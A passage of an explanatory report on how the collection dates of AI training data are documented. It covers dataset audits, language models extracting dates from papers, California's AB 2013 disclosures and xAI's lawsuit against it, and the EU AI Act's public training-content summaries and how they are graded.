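In the first row, links to papers appear on the websites that display a slot for them, in some cases without any work by the person who uploads the data. Dataset makers' habits are an unlikely explanation, because nearly everyone on two websites would have to care about linking to papers while nobody on the other two did.

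The same would probably happen with a date field, but Rondina and colleagues didn't test this. They illustrate their explanation with other items, and they compared existing websites, which attract different datasets and users, instead of adding a field to one and observing the effect. Still, the websites' owners are better placed to change the 19% than anyone who writes another template, because every uploader has to use their form.

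A dedicated field also makes a missing answer easier to interpret. According to the appendices, when a form has no field for missing values, people tend to mention them only if there are some. If they aren't mentioned, a reader can't tell whether the data is complete or nobody thought about it. A missing date is less ambiguous, since every dataset has a collection date. It shows only that nobody wrote the date down, not whether anyone still knows it.

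### Six hundred dataset papers

*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), a larger and newer audit, examined papers instead of download pages. It covered 602 papers that introduce datasets, mostly datasets with many downloads on Hugging Face, and recorded which of 30 Croissant fields could be filled in from each paper. A language model drafted the entries. At least three people then checked each entry for 102 of the papers, but nobody checked the drafts for the other 500.

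The collection period appeared in 26% of the checked papers and 21% of the others, or about 22% of all 602. By contrast, all of the checked papers and 99% of the others described how the data was collected. The most common date was the publication date, which appeared in all of the checked papers and 89% of the others. The data is at least as old as that date, but its content could be much older.

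The two audits found similar shares, 19% and 22%, although they used different sources. Rondina and colleagues did not check papers, and Arda and colleagues did not check download pages. Someone who consults both will find a date for more datasets than either figure suggests, though the studies don't show for how many. Neither audit counted how often makers gave the date of the content itself, although that date matters more for judging whether a record is outdated.

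The shares also seem low next to the number of datasheets. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 dataset papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and found datasheets with 48% of the papers from 2021, 62% from 2022 and 53% from 2023. The drop in 2023 may be partly due to chance, because the review covered only 80 of that year's 193 papers. Each of those datasheets should state the collection period. The gap doesn't show that half of the makers skip the question, because the papers in Arda and colleagues' collection come from many conferences and years, and a datasheet in a separate file would not have counted.

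The distinction between creation and collection matters for most of these datasets, because 136 of the 238 papers (57%) used data that someone else had already generated and recorded, for instance by downloading or scraping it. In 72 papers, researchers collected data directly from people or their surroundings with their own equipment, so the two dates are the same. Wu and colleagues found that these 72 papers generally described the collection in detail, while the origin of reused data was often hard to trace. The documentation is therefore weakest where the two dates are most likely to differ.

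### How well language models find the dates

If a paper includes the collection period, a language model may be able to copy it into the Croissant file. Arda and colleagues tested this on 88 of the checked papers, 24 of which included one. They ranked several models by a score between 0 and 1, with half a point for a partly correct answer.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.83 on this field, GPT-5.4 scored 0.79, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model across all 30 fields, scored 0.74. Mistral Small 4 scored lowest, at 0.26. There were only 24 dates to find, so the differences among the top three may be due to chance. Newer models probably do better.

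The score penalizes invented dates as well as missed ones. When a paper had no date, an invented date counted as zero, and the paper was excluded if the model correctly left the field blank. Suppose a model finds 20 of 24 dates, misses 4 and invents dates for another 4 papers. Its score is 20 out of 28, or 0.71, although it found 83% of the dates. Invented dates are worse for users than missed ones, because a blank field at least prompts someone to look further.

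Sonnet 4.6 did worse on this field when it read less of the paper. In one version of the system, it first picked out the passages that seemed relevant and then searched only those, and its score fell from 0.74 to 0.55. For one medical dataset, it left the field blank even though the paper's main description gave the period as 2007 to 2024. It found those dates when it read the whole paper. Dates may appear anywhere in a paper, as easily in a sentence about the hospital or the crawler as under a heading on collection.

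Using GPT-5.4 is cheap, at about 9 cents per paper. People added more than 32,000 datasets a month to Hugging Face in 2025, and if each had a paper, reading them all would cost about $3,000 a month. But no model can find a date that the authors left out, and about 78% of the papers had none. Arda and colleagues suggest having a program draft the fields when authors submit a paper, then having the authors check them. That timing suits dates well because authors who see an empty field can still fill it from memory.

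### Objections from the people who fill in the forms

Many practitioners find documentation too much work. In a 2022 study, Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company and had them answer questions from the datasheet. The practitioners wanted documentation that fitted into their existing tools and was automated as much as possible. They also didn't see how the questions related to responsible AI, which is the usual reason for asking them.

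Pushkarna and colleagues ran into related problems when they helped 12 teams, also at a large technology company, write 22 Data Cards. The teams found it easier to describe new datasets or new versions than old ones, often because the people involved had forgotten or lost the details. In a separate study, 30 experts from the company readily gave examples of bad documentation but couldn't name a good one. For *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) read the documentation of 114 datasets that contain human voices. They also expect that applying the new formats to older datasets will take extensive effort.

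The objection carries some weight against a whole datasheet, which has 57 questions, but much less against the date alone. A team that has just finished a crawl can write down the month in a few seconds. If it doesn't, other people have to work out the date later, with more effort. Ding and colleagues, for example, had to identify the survey behind the Adult dataset 27 years after it took place.

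The doubt about usefulness is harder to dismiss, because most forms have room for only one date range for the whole dataset or for each source, which would not have solved the dating problems in the hospital and court records. A range is enough for coarser checks, such as whether a crawl took place before ChatGPT's release or whether police data overlaps with a period of unlawful stops. A practitioner who has never needed such a check may fairly conclude that the field has little value. A date on every record would be much more useful and would often take less effort, because software can add it.

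### What software can log by itself

Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the datasheet because they want dataset makers to think about what they are doing, and a program that fills in the answers would defeat that purpose. Pushkarna and colleagues, however, recommend automation for statistics such as the size of the training and test sets, because it is more accurate.

For dates, each side is right about a different part of the datasheet's question. Typing in the day a crawler ran gives the dataset's maker little insight, and software can record such dates automatically. The crawler already has the time of each download, and labelling software can just as easily store the time of each label. The second half of the question, whether the content is as recent as the collection, does require thought. A maker who has to answer it may notice that a 2023 crawl contains many copies of Wikipedia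 articles from 2019.

Automatic logging can work well. Rondina and colleagues found update information for all 25 datasets from Hugging Face, because the website keeps a public history of every change to the files. Only one of the same 25 pages gave the collection period, which a person had to write by hand.

The history begins when someone uploads the files, so it can't replace a record of the collection period. A dataset that researchers collected in 2016 may have a first entry from 2022. Automatic dates can also change unnoticed, for example when someone copies a file. The safest method is to store the date as a value in the data when it is collected, so that later copying won't change it.

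Hugging Face automatically generates Croissant files for datasets in common formats, using the names and types of the columns, so a date column named "crawled" appears in the file without anyone filling in a form. The name has to be specific, since a column named only "date" could hold the day someone wrote a page, downloaded it or labelled it.

### What conferences and repositories require

NeurIPS has the strongest dataset documentation rule in machine-learning research. According to Arda and colleagues, everyone who submits a dataset to the 2026 conference must include a Croissant file with the responsible-AI fields. In a survey after the 2025 conference, 16% of authors reported difficulties with their submission, mainly because of limits on where they could host the data and trouble generating the Croissant file.

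The basic Croissant format requires a publication date but not a collection period, so requiring a Croissant file does not necessarily make people record when they collected the data. NeurIPS is also small compared with the places where people publish data. It had 193 dataset papers in 2023, while people now add about 1,000 datasets to Hugging Face in an average day.

Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML all support Croissant, and more than 700,000 datasets have a Croissant file, but Hutiri and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such standards were not yet widely adopted. Both can be true because the websites generate most of these files from the data. They can fill in file names and columns automatically, but a person has to supply the collection period. Arda and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of Hugging Face, which found that people had completed the responsible-AI sections of dataset descriptions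 less than 2% of the time.

Many datasets are stored in places that have no fields for describing them. Among the 238 NeurIPS papers, Wu and colleagues found 44 whose data was on a personal or laboratory website and 32 that used Google Drive. Another 34 used Zenodo, a public archive that has description fields and gives each dataset a permanent identifier. A conference could improve documentation by limiting where authors may put their data, although hosting limits were already one of the main complaints in 2025.

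Outside research, some developers now have a legal duty to disclose information about training data in California and the EU. For everyone else, giving the date is still voluntary. A repository could require the collection period but accept "unknown" as an answer, which Gebru and colleagues gave in a datasheet for a dataset that other people had made. Old datasets whose makers have forgotten the details could then still be accepted, and users would know that asking the makers for the date wouldn't help.

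## California's training data transparency law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI to publish two kinds of date about their training data since January 1, 2026. The governor signed the bill in September 2024, and it is now section 3111 of the state's Civil Code. Several large developers have complied at least in part, but readers can rarely tell from their disclosures how old a particular model's training data is.

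### Who has to publish, and which dates

The law applies to any person, company or government agency that builds a generative AI system for public use or substantially modifies one. It defines generative AI as systems that can produce content such as text, images, video or audio that resembles their training data, according to *California's AB 2013* (2025), a guide by the law firm Goodwin. Retraining or fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes how the system works or performs, so a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model may have to publish a summary too. The law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for models that anyone can download, as Popular AI points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). It covers free and paid systems released since January 1, 2022. It exempts systems whose only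 purpose is security or operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal agencies.

The law covers only generative AI, so it leaves out most of the models in the earlier sections. A kidney injury model, a credit model and COMPAS all predict outcomes. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace how the bill originally covered AI in general and how the legislature narrowed it after opponents objected to the broad definition. The California Labor Federation had supported the bill because employers might use AI to hire people and judge their performance, but the final law doesn't require developers to disclose anything about a program that only scores applicants.

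The developer must post a summary on its website that covers 12 items, including two about dates. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* lists these as "the time period during which the data in the datasets were collected", with a notice if collection is ongoing, and "the dates the datasets were first used" in developing the system. The legislature re-enacted the section in 2025 as part of AB 1170, an act on the "Maintenance of the Codes". Both date items are unchanged in the amended text, which appears in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*.

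The law doesn't require developers to report when data was created or labeled. For the 2015 page about a company director, the developer would have to report only the dates of the crawl (2023) and first use (2025).

### What the developers published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives one answer for all of the company's systems. OpenAI started collecting data in approximately 2018, still collects it, and first used its datasets in 2021. (Its filing under EU law gives a different start date.)

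Suppose someone uses one OpenAI model from 2023 and another from 2026. OpenAI gives the same collection dates for both. The user already knows that the older model's data was collected before its release. The user learns from the dates only that OpenAI collected nothing before about 2018, and text collected in 2018 could have been written long before then.

The year 2021 is also odd, because OpenAI had already released GPT-2, a model trained on web text, in 2019. The company may mean only the systems covered by the law, those released since 2022, but it doesn't explain.

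According to Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), the company began collecting and using outside data for pretraining in 2022, the year it was founded. It still collects data from its own products for fine-tuning and other later training. The statement doesn't give an end date for the pretraining data, so users can't tell from it how recent the model's general knowledge can be.

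Johnston quotes Anthropic's document in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* For publicly available data, Anthropic writes that the collection period "varies by model version" and refers readers to the system card, the report it publishes with each model. Data from other sources arrives continuously. Referring readers to system cards could be the best of the three answers, since every model would have its own dates. But Johnston found no collection period in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the company's newest public model. The card for Claude Haiku 4.5 gives an end date for its web data. Anthropic's help site also gives end dates for some older models, such as August 2023 for Claude Haiku 3 and July 2024 for Claude Haiku 3.5.

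| Developer | Collection period | First use | Can a reader date one model's data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 2018 to today | 2021 | No |
| Inflection AI | From 2022, with no end date for pretraining | 2022 | Only that collection began in 2022 or later |
| Anthropic | In each model's system card | None found by Johnston | For some models, from other documents |

Google has a single brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Ads to Gemini, according to Shen and colleagues. A statement that broad can hardly show when the training data for any one model was collected. Johnston considers xAI's disclosure about as vague as OpenAI's.

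The wording of the law suggests that the legislature wanted more specific answers. Developers must describe the datasets behind "the" system, and they must provide documentation before each new release or substantial modification. An answer like "since 2018 and ongoing" stays true for every future release, so the company never has to update it. The notice that collection is ongoing makes sense for a dataset that keeps growing, but the data used to train any one version of a model ended on some date, and the developer could give that date.

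A more useful answer needn't be long. For an invented model, it could read:

- Web pages: crawled from January 2019 to February 2025, first used in March 2025.
- Licensed news archive: obtained in May 2024, first used in March 2025.
- Answers written by human trainers: collected from October 2024 to April 2025, first used in May 2025.

This summary doesn't name any website, newspaper or contractor. A user could see that the model has no training data from after April 2025 and that its web pages may include AI-written text, but not how old the pages or newspaper articles are, because the law doesn't require developers to disclose when the text was written.

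### Whether first-use dates are useless

Johnston criticises the law as well as the companies, and gives first-use dates as an example of unimportant detail that it requires. That criticism is right when a company gives one answer for all its models. OpenAI has kept collecting data since 2021, so readers can't learn from that year what data a later model was trained on.

A first-use date for each dataset would have some value. Unless a dataset keeps growing, it can't contain anything newer than its first use, so that date gives a latest possible date for the data when nobody recorded the collection period, as is common for older datasets. If both dates are known, the gap between them shows how old the data already was when training began. For example, a dataset that a developer finished collecting in 2019 and first used in 2024 was at least four years old by then. But a developer who can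 give only one should give the collection period, which bears more directly on the data's age.

### The argument over detail

The law doesn't define "high-level summary". An earlier version of the bill required "a description", but the legislature weakened this to a "high-level summary" after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets, vague terms and technical feasibility.

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping their summaries brief. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compares a company's choice and treatment of datasets to a "secret recipe". Companies run expensive experiments to find out which data improves a model, and a public summary could let competitors learn the results without running the experiments themselves. No official guidance defines the line between an adequate summary and disclosure of a trade secret. The law also covers systems released more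 than two years before the governor signed it, so developers may have to reconstruct dates that nobody had asked them to record.

The argument for secrecy is weaker for dates than for sources. Anthropic already publishes training data end dates for individual models. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) explains that general information is harder to protect as a trade secret because it reveals less. A competitor would learn little about how to build a better model from the month in which a web crawl ended. The first-use date of a specific licensed dataset could reveal more, such as when a company began work on a new product, but a developer can describe the dataset in general terms.

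Critics reply that such brief answers defeat the purpose of the law. The law's author, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to "better evaluate if they have confidence in the AI system", according to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*. Hattingh argues that date ranges can show where a model's responses may rely on outdated data. To use them this way, someone asking about current tax rules would need the range for the model they are using, so "2018 to today" would not help them.

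Johnston thinks Anthropic's document fails even the law's minimum requirements, on dates and in other respects. The document gives the amount of training data as "billions of tokens", though Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Johnston still calls it possibly the best disclosure among its peers. Shen and colleagues conclude that the documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all too vague to change how companies train their models.

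The law sets no penalty of its own. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expects the state's attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. As of January 2026, the attorney general had issued no guidance and taken no action. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance. At the end of November, Popular AI still described enforcement only as a possibility.

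Without enforcement, the first disclosures can become the standard for everyone else. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) predicted this within weeks, and Goodwin reported that many developers had been waiting to see what the large companies would write. A company that publishes exact dates for every dataset takes on extra work, and perhaps some risk, for no legal benefit.

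California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but lets them redact trade secrets. With a similar rule in AB 2013, the state could ask for exact dates and let companies withhold the few that are sensitive. Companies might redact too much, however, and Hattingh warns that trade secret exemptions create problems of their own.

### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), which develops the chatbot Grok, sued California on December 29, 2025. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. The next day it published a limited disclosure, which it said revealed no secrets.

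On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the reasoning on each claim:

- **Trade secrets.** xAI had argued mostly in generalities about the industry. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that its methods of cleaning data were distinctive, so the judge couldn't identify a secret that the law would expose.
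- **Vagueness.** xAI objected that the law doesn't define "dataset", but it had used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty. The judge found the claim too abstract at this stage.
- **Free speech.** xAI came closest here, with a "distinct possibility" of winning. To suspend the law, it had to show that it was likely to win.

The free speech claim depends on how strictly the courts examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would have to show that the law serves a compelling purpose and is closely fitted to it. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, meaning information that helps customers choose a product, and applied an intermediate test. That test requires the law to serve a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. California and its supporters would prefer an even more lenient standard, according to Transformer's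 *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

xAI's trade-secret claim depends on how much detail California demands. As Sokhansanj points out, if the attorney general accepts OpenAI's and Anthropic's brief summaries, xAI can hardly argue that complying would reveal anything valuable. If California insisted on a list of datasets with exact dates, xAI's argument would be stronger. The state therefore has some reason to leave "high-level" undefined until the case is over, although it has never given this reason. It has also declined to rule out action against xAI, which helped persuade the judge that the company had the right to sue.

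Supporters of the law argue in a brief, summarised by S.T.O.P. (2026), that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business. This is weak evidence that a stricter reading of the law would also do no harm, because xAI's disclosure was short and the company says full compliance would require more.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. By November 28 the court had not published a decision. The proceedings before Judge Bernal are on hold, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

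The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now. A broad ruling for xAI on free speech could still threaten other disclosure laws, including SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. A ruling for California would keep the two date items in force, but it wouldn't necessarily settle whether a date range of "approximately 2018" to today is adequate. The attorney general could settle that by issuing guidance or suing a developer, or the legislature could require separate dates for each model.

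## The EU's public summary of training content

The EU's AI Act has more precise rules than AB 2013, California's training data transparency law, for how developers must present dates. Under Article 53(1)(d), every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training content using an official template. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The template has separate fields for several dates, but the large developers have mostly filled them in vaguely. Even a complete summary would show when the provider collected its data, not when people created it.

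### The date fields

The European Commission published the template and its instructions on July 24, 2025, in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty to publish a summary began on August 2, 2025, for new models, including those that anyone can download for free. Providers of older models have until August 2, 2027. They may leave gaps where they have lost information, but they must state and justify them.

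The provider gives one date for the whole model, the month and year in which it last obtained any training data, and says whether it keeps training the model on newer data. The other dates depend on the source.

| Source of the data | Dates in the template |
|---|---|
| Pages the provider crawled itself | First and last month of collection |
| Large public datasets | None if the provider gives a link; otherwise approximate start and end, or "not known" |
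| Smaller public datasets | Approximate start and end, optional |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | None |
| Other private datasets | Period of collection, optional |
| Conversations and other user data | None |
| Text or images from other AI models | None |
| Data that people wrote or labelled for the provider | None |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind, such as text or images.

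For licensed data, the provider only ticks a box and names the type of content. The Commission reasons that the rightsholders signed the agreements and already know what they contain. This is a good reason where rightsholders are concerned, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know whether a model learned from a newspaper's articles up to 2019 or up to 2026.

The template has dates for web pages but none for human-made data such as labels. This gap may matter even more, because Longpre and colleagues found that outdated labelled examples did far more damage than outdated pretraining text.

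A provider that trains on synthetic data must name the AI models that generated it, if they are on the market. This indirectly gives an earliest possible date for the data, because a model's output can't be older than the model. But text that a model wrote in 2026 may already have been outdated when it was written, because the model's own training data may have ended in 2025.

### Dates for copyright holders

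According to the European Commission's notice, the summary should help people enforce copyright and data protection rights, let companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is, support research, and make markets more competitive. The notice doesn't mention drift or outdated records, although research into a model's limitations could include them. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the period of collection among the details that rightsholders will receive.

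For copyright, the collection date is the right date to ask for. EU law lets publishers reserve their rights against text and data mining, and whether a developer respected the reservation depends on when it copied the page. Suppose a newspaper blocks all AI crawlers in July 2023. A developer that finished crawling in 2022 was unaffected by the block. If a developer started crawling in 2024 and has the newspaper's articles anyway, it either ignored the block or got them from someone else. The age of an article makes no difference, so the block applies to a 1990 article crawled in 2024.

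To judge whether a model's knowledge is outdated, a user needs to know what period the training text describes, rather than when it was collected. A 1990 article describes the world of 1990, no matter when a crawler copied it.

### GPT-6 Astra and crawling since 2013

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated September 2, one day before the model reached the EU market. In the field for the latest collection date, OpenAI writes that the datasets come from varying periods, "with some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". Because of the word "some", this would still be true if OpenAI had collected half of its data after August 6. OpenAI probably means that it stopped collecting on that date, but a researcher who needs a strict limit can't rely on this.

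Anthropic uses similar wording, stating that "some data was collected up to" a given date. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that tracks the summaries, quotes this phrase in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and calls such language incomplete and misleading from a legal standpoint. But the group credits Anthropic with publishing separate summaries for models in the same family, which often reveal differences between the models.

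Even if August 6 is the true end date, it doesn't show how much GPT-6 Astra knows about the summer of 2026. OpenAI's own crawling ended in about May, so the data from the next two months must have come from elsewhere, such as conversations with users, other AI models, hired professionals or a newer Common Crawl snapshot. The summary doesn't show which.

The start of the crawling period is harder to explain. OpenAI gives "approximately March 2013" and names only its own crawler, GPTBot, but the company was founded in December 2015 and can't have crawled anything in 2013. Its California document dates the start of data collection to about 2018, and neither document explains the five-year difference. Perhaps OpenAI bought or downloaded older crawls, then used the date of the original download in the EU summary and the date of its own first collection in the California document. However, the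 EU template has a separate section for public collections such as Common Crawl, so their dates shouldn't appear in this field.

OpenAI lists Common Crawl as a large public dataset without naming any snapshots. The snapshots' names would have dated this part of the data to within about two weeks. According to the AI Accountability Lab, most providers that use Common Crawl leave out the version. The template makes it easy to do so. It gives "snapshots of common crawl" as an example of public datasets, which suggests that each snapshot counts separately. But if a provider used a hundred snapshots of equal size, each would be 1% of the text and fall below the 3% threshold for naming a dataset. If all the snapshots count as one dataset, the provider can argue that the name "Common Crawl" and a link are enough.

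OpenAI also applies its descriptions of the types and amounts of data to "all subsequent releases" of GPT-6 Astra. If a later release is trained on newer data, the August date will be wrong for it. The Commission expects providers to update their summaries every six months when they train a model further, or sooner if the new data materially changes the summary.

### One date for the Gemini 3 family

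Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro, which reached the EU market in November 2025, and the models based on it. In both date fields, Google answers that the knowledge cutoff is January 2025 and that the company may update models periodically after that. This answer omits the start of the crawling period. It also doesn't answer the question about continued training, because Google writes only that it "may" update the models.

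A knowledge cutoff can differ from the latest date of collection. Google also trained on synthetic data from models in the Gemini 3 family. A model that learned from text up to January 2025 can't have written anything before then, so this part of the training data is almost certainly newer than the only date in the summary. The template covers data from every stage of training, so this text counts even though Google generated it rather than collected it.

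The summary names seven other members of the family, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, but gives no separate cutoff for any of them. The Commission allows one summary to cover several models only if their individual summaries would be identical. The Dublin group evidently doubts that these models meet that condition, because it counts Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite among the models without a summary even though Google's document names it.

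### What a small developer can publish

Apertus is a Swiss family of open models whose makers also publish the training data. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists April 28, 2026 as the end date of the pretraining data for version 1.5. The summary names each large dataset, with links, and refers to a complete list of the smaller ones.

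| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro family | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the EU market | September 3, 2026 | November 2025 | July 14, 2026 |
| Latest data | "Some data" no later than August 6, 2026 | Knowledge cutoff of January 2025 | Pretraining cutoff of April 28, 2026 |
| Own crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 | Knowledge cutoff of January 2025 | No dates |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, no snapshots | None named | Named, with links |

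The links are more useful than the dates because anyone can download the datasets and check their age directly. Thomas and colleagues easily divided three similar web collections by year, and Apertus uses later versions of two of them. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can check the age of the training data for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini in this way.

The Swiss summary also has gaps. It has "yes" ticked for the use of crawlers but omits their names and the collection period. The text comes mainly from public datasets based on Common Crawl, so the tick may be a mistake. The April cutoff covers only pretraining, so some of the other training data may be more recent.

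According to the summary, the developers removed every website that was blocking common AI crawlers in January 2025, including its pages in crawls dating back to 2013. They used the same list of sites for version 1.5. A publisher that started blocking these crawlers in June 2025 can therefore tell that its older pages may still be in the data.

A poor summary can still contain a useful date. The Dublin group gave DeepSeek's summary for its V4 model some of its lowest grades, but *Re-Search* took the model's training cutoff from that summary, and the date was probably off by only about two months.

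### Why one range for a whole corpus tells so little

A range such as "March 2013 to May 2026" depends on only two pages, the oldest and the newest. A developer could delete 99% of the pages from before 2020 without changing the range, so two models with the same range could have been trained on different data.

| When the crawler copied the pages | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 to December 2018 | 70% | 5% |
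| January 2019 to November 2022 | 25% | 15% |
| December 2022 to May 2026 | 5% | 80% |

At most 5% of model A's pages can contain text from ChatGPT, because crawlers copied the rest before ChatGPT was released. For model B the limit is 80%. If a company replaced its director in 2024, few of model A's pages could mention the new one. Many more of model B's pages could, although some of those will be old pages that a crawler copied late. A user choosing between the models can't distinguish them by their summaries.

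A user also can't assume that the pages are spread evenly over time. If they were, about 26% of GPT-6 Astra's crawled pages would come from after ChatGPT's release (42 of 159 months). But the web has grown, crawlers have become faster, and developers often prefer recent or older text, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

A single date range for the whole crawl also hides differences between sources. For example, RedPajama matched Wikipedia articles from 2019, although its newest web data was from 2023. Both dates fall within the crawling period, so readers could not have seen this difference from the range.

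The range doesn't work well for its official purpose either. The newspaper that blocked crawlers in July 2023 can tell from "2013 to 2026" that OpenAI crawled the web before and after the block, but not when OpenAI copied the newspaper's articles.

A better field would record the share of text collected in each year. For GPT-6 Astra that would take 14 percentages, which a developer that has kept its snapshots separate could compute automatically. The Commission decided against requiring "the exact mix and composition of data sources" to protect trade secrets. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own version of the template, criticises this choice in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. It wanted exact figures on the size and composition of datasets but got broad ranges.

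The trade secret argument is stronger here than for a simple end date. The share of text from each year could reveal to competitors that a company gets better results with recent pages. But the template already lets providers report the amount of data in one of three very wide ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The Commission could do the same for dates and let providers tick "under 10%", "10% to 50%" or "over 50%" for a few periods. The summaries for model A and model B would then differ without either developer revealing much.

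### How the Dublin group grades the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) wrote the academic paper behind the Dublin tracker, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They broke the template down into 242 questions, such as whether the summary names the provider and whether it gives the provider's contact details. An evaluator scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and important questions count for more. The scores go into two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (how easily people can find and understand it).

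In January 2026 they could find only four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss group, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. They also graded a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, and Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft, which released Phi-4 in December 2024 and doesn't have to publish a summary for it until August 2027.

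By August 7 the group had found 39 summaries and believed that 20 were missing. By early December, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, it had found 80 and judged 46 to be missing. Both numbers grew partly because companies kept releasing models. The count of 46 is preliminary. It covers models for which the group thinks a summary is due but couldn't find one, so some summaries may exist on pages it missed. The 46 include Claude Haiku 4.5, for which Anthropic's pages give two different cutoffs.

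The group had graded 64 of the 80 by then. The table shows some of the results.

| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
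| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

Pleias, a small French company that trains on open data, has the best grades. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta gets more than a C+ on either measure. These companies have far more staff for such work than Pleias or a Swiss university project, so lack of money can't be the reason. They do have more to lose than a developer that uses only open data and has no sources to hide, because naming sources is risky for a company in the middle of copyright lawsuits.

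The grades are a poor guide to how well a summary documents dates. The eight parts into which the group divides the template count equally, so losing a quarter of the marks in one part lowers the total by only about three points. Apertus 1.5 got an A+ for usefulness even though its summary gives no crawling period. The group also leaves questions that don't apply out of the score, which favours models with few kinds of data. Bria AI trains only on licensed images, and the only date field in the template that covers them is the one for the whole model. Its summary got a B+ and an A in January, although a reader could learn almost nothing from it about the age of the images.

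The scores also depend partly on judgement. In January one person graded each summary and a second checked the grades. They recorded no disagreements, but the second person had seen the first one's scores, so this doesn't show that two people working separately would agree. Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't yet tested their questions with publishers, providers or the AI Office.

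### Replies from the companies and first steps by the AI Office

According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required. Mistral didn't reply. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article, still found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Open Future had already complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that large providers were ignoring even the weakened template.

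Blankvoort and colleagues contacted the four providers whose summaries they had found, but only the Swiss group had replied by the time they wrote their paper. The group confirmed the problems and promised to take them into account next time. Its next summary was nevertheless graded B+ for transparency, down from an A for the first.

Most of the large companies published their summaries only when fines became possible. On August 2, 2026, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, gained the power to demand information, order changes and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mätzler describes the Office's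 approach before that date as very cooperative.

Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, explained the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law. It wrote to developers that hadn't published the training data form or hadn't answered earlier informal questions. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine. Virkkunen discussed copyright and security but didn't address vague dates.

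Fines will take longer. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* that the procedural rules were still a draft in October. Under the draft, the Office would have five years to fine a company, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to ten years in total. A provider with a vague summary therefore can't rely on the time limit expiring soon.

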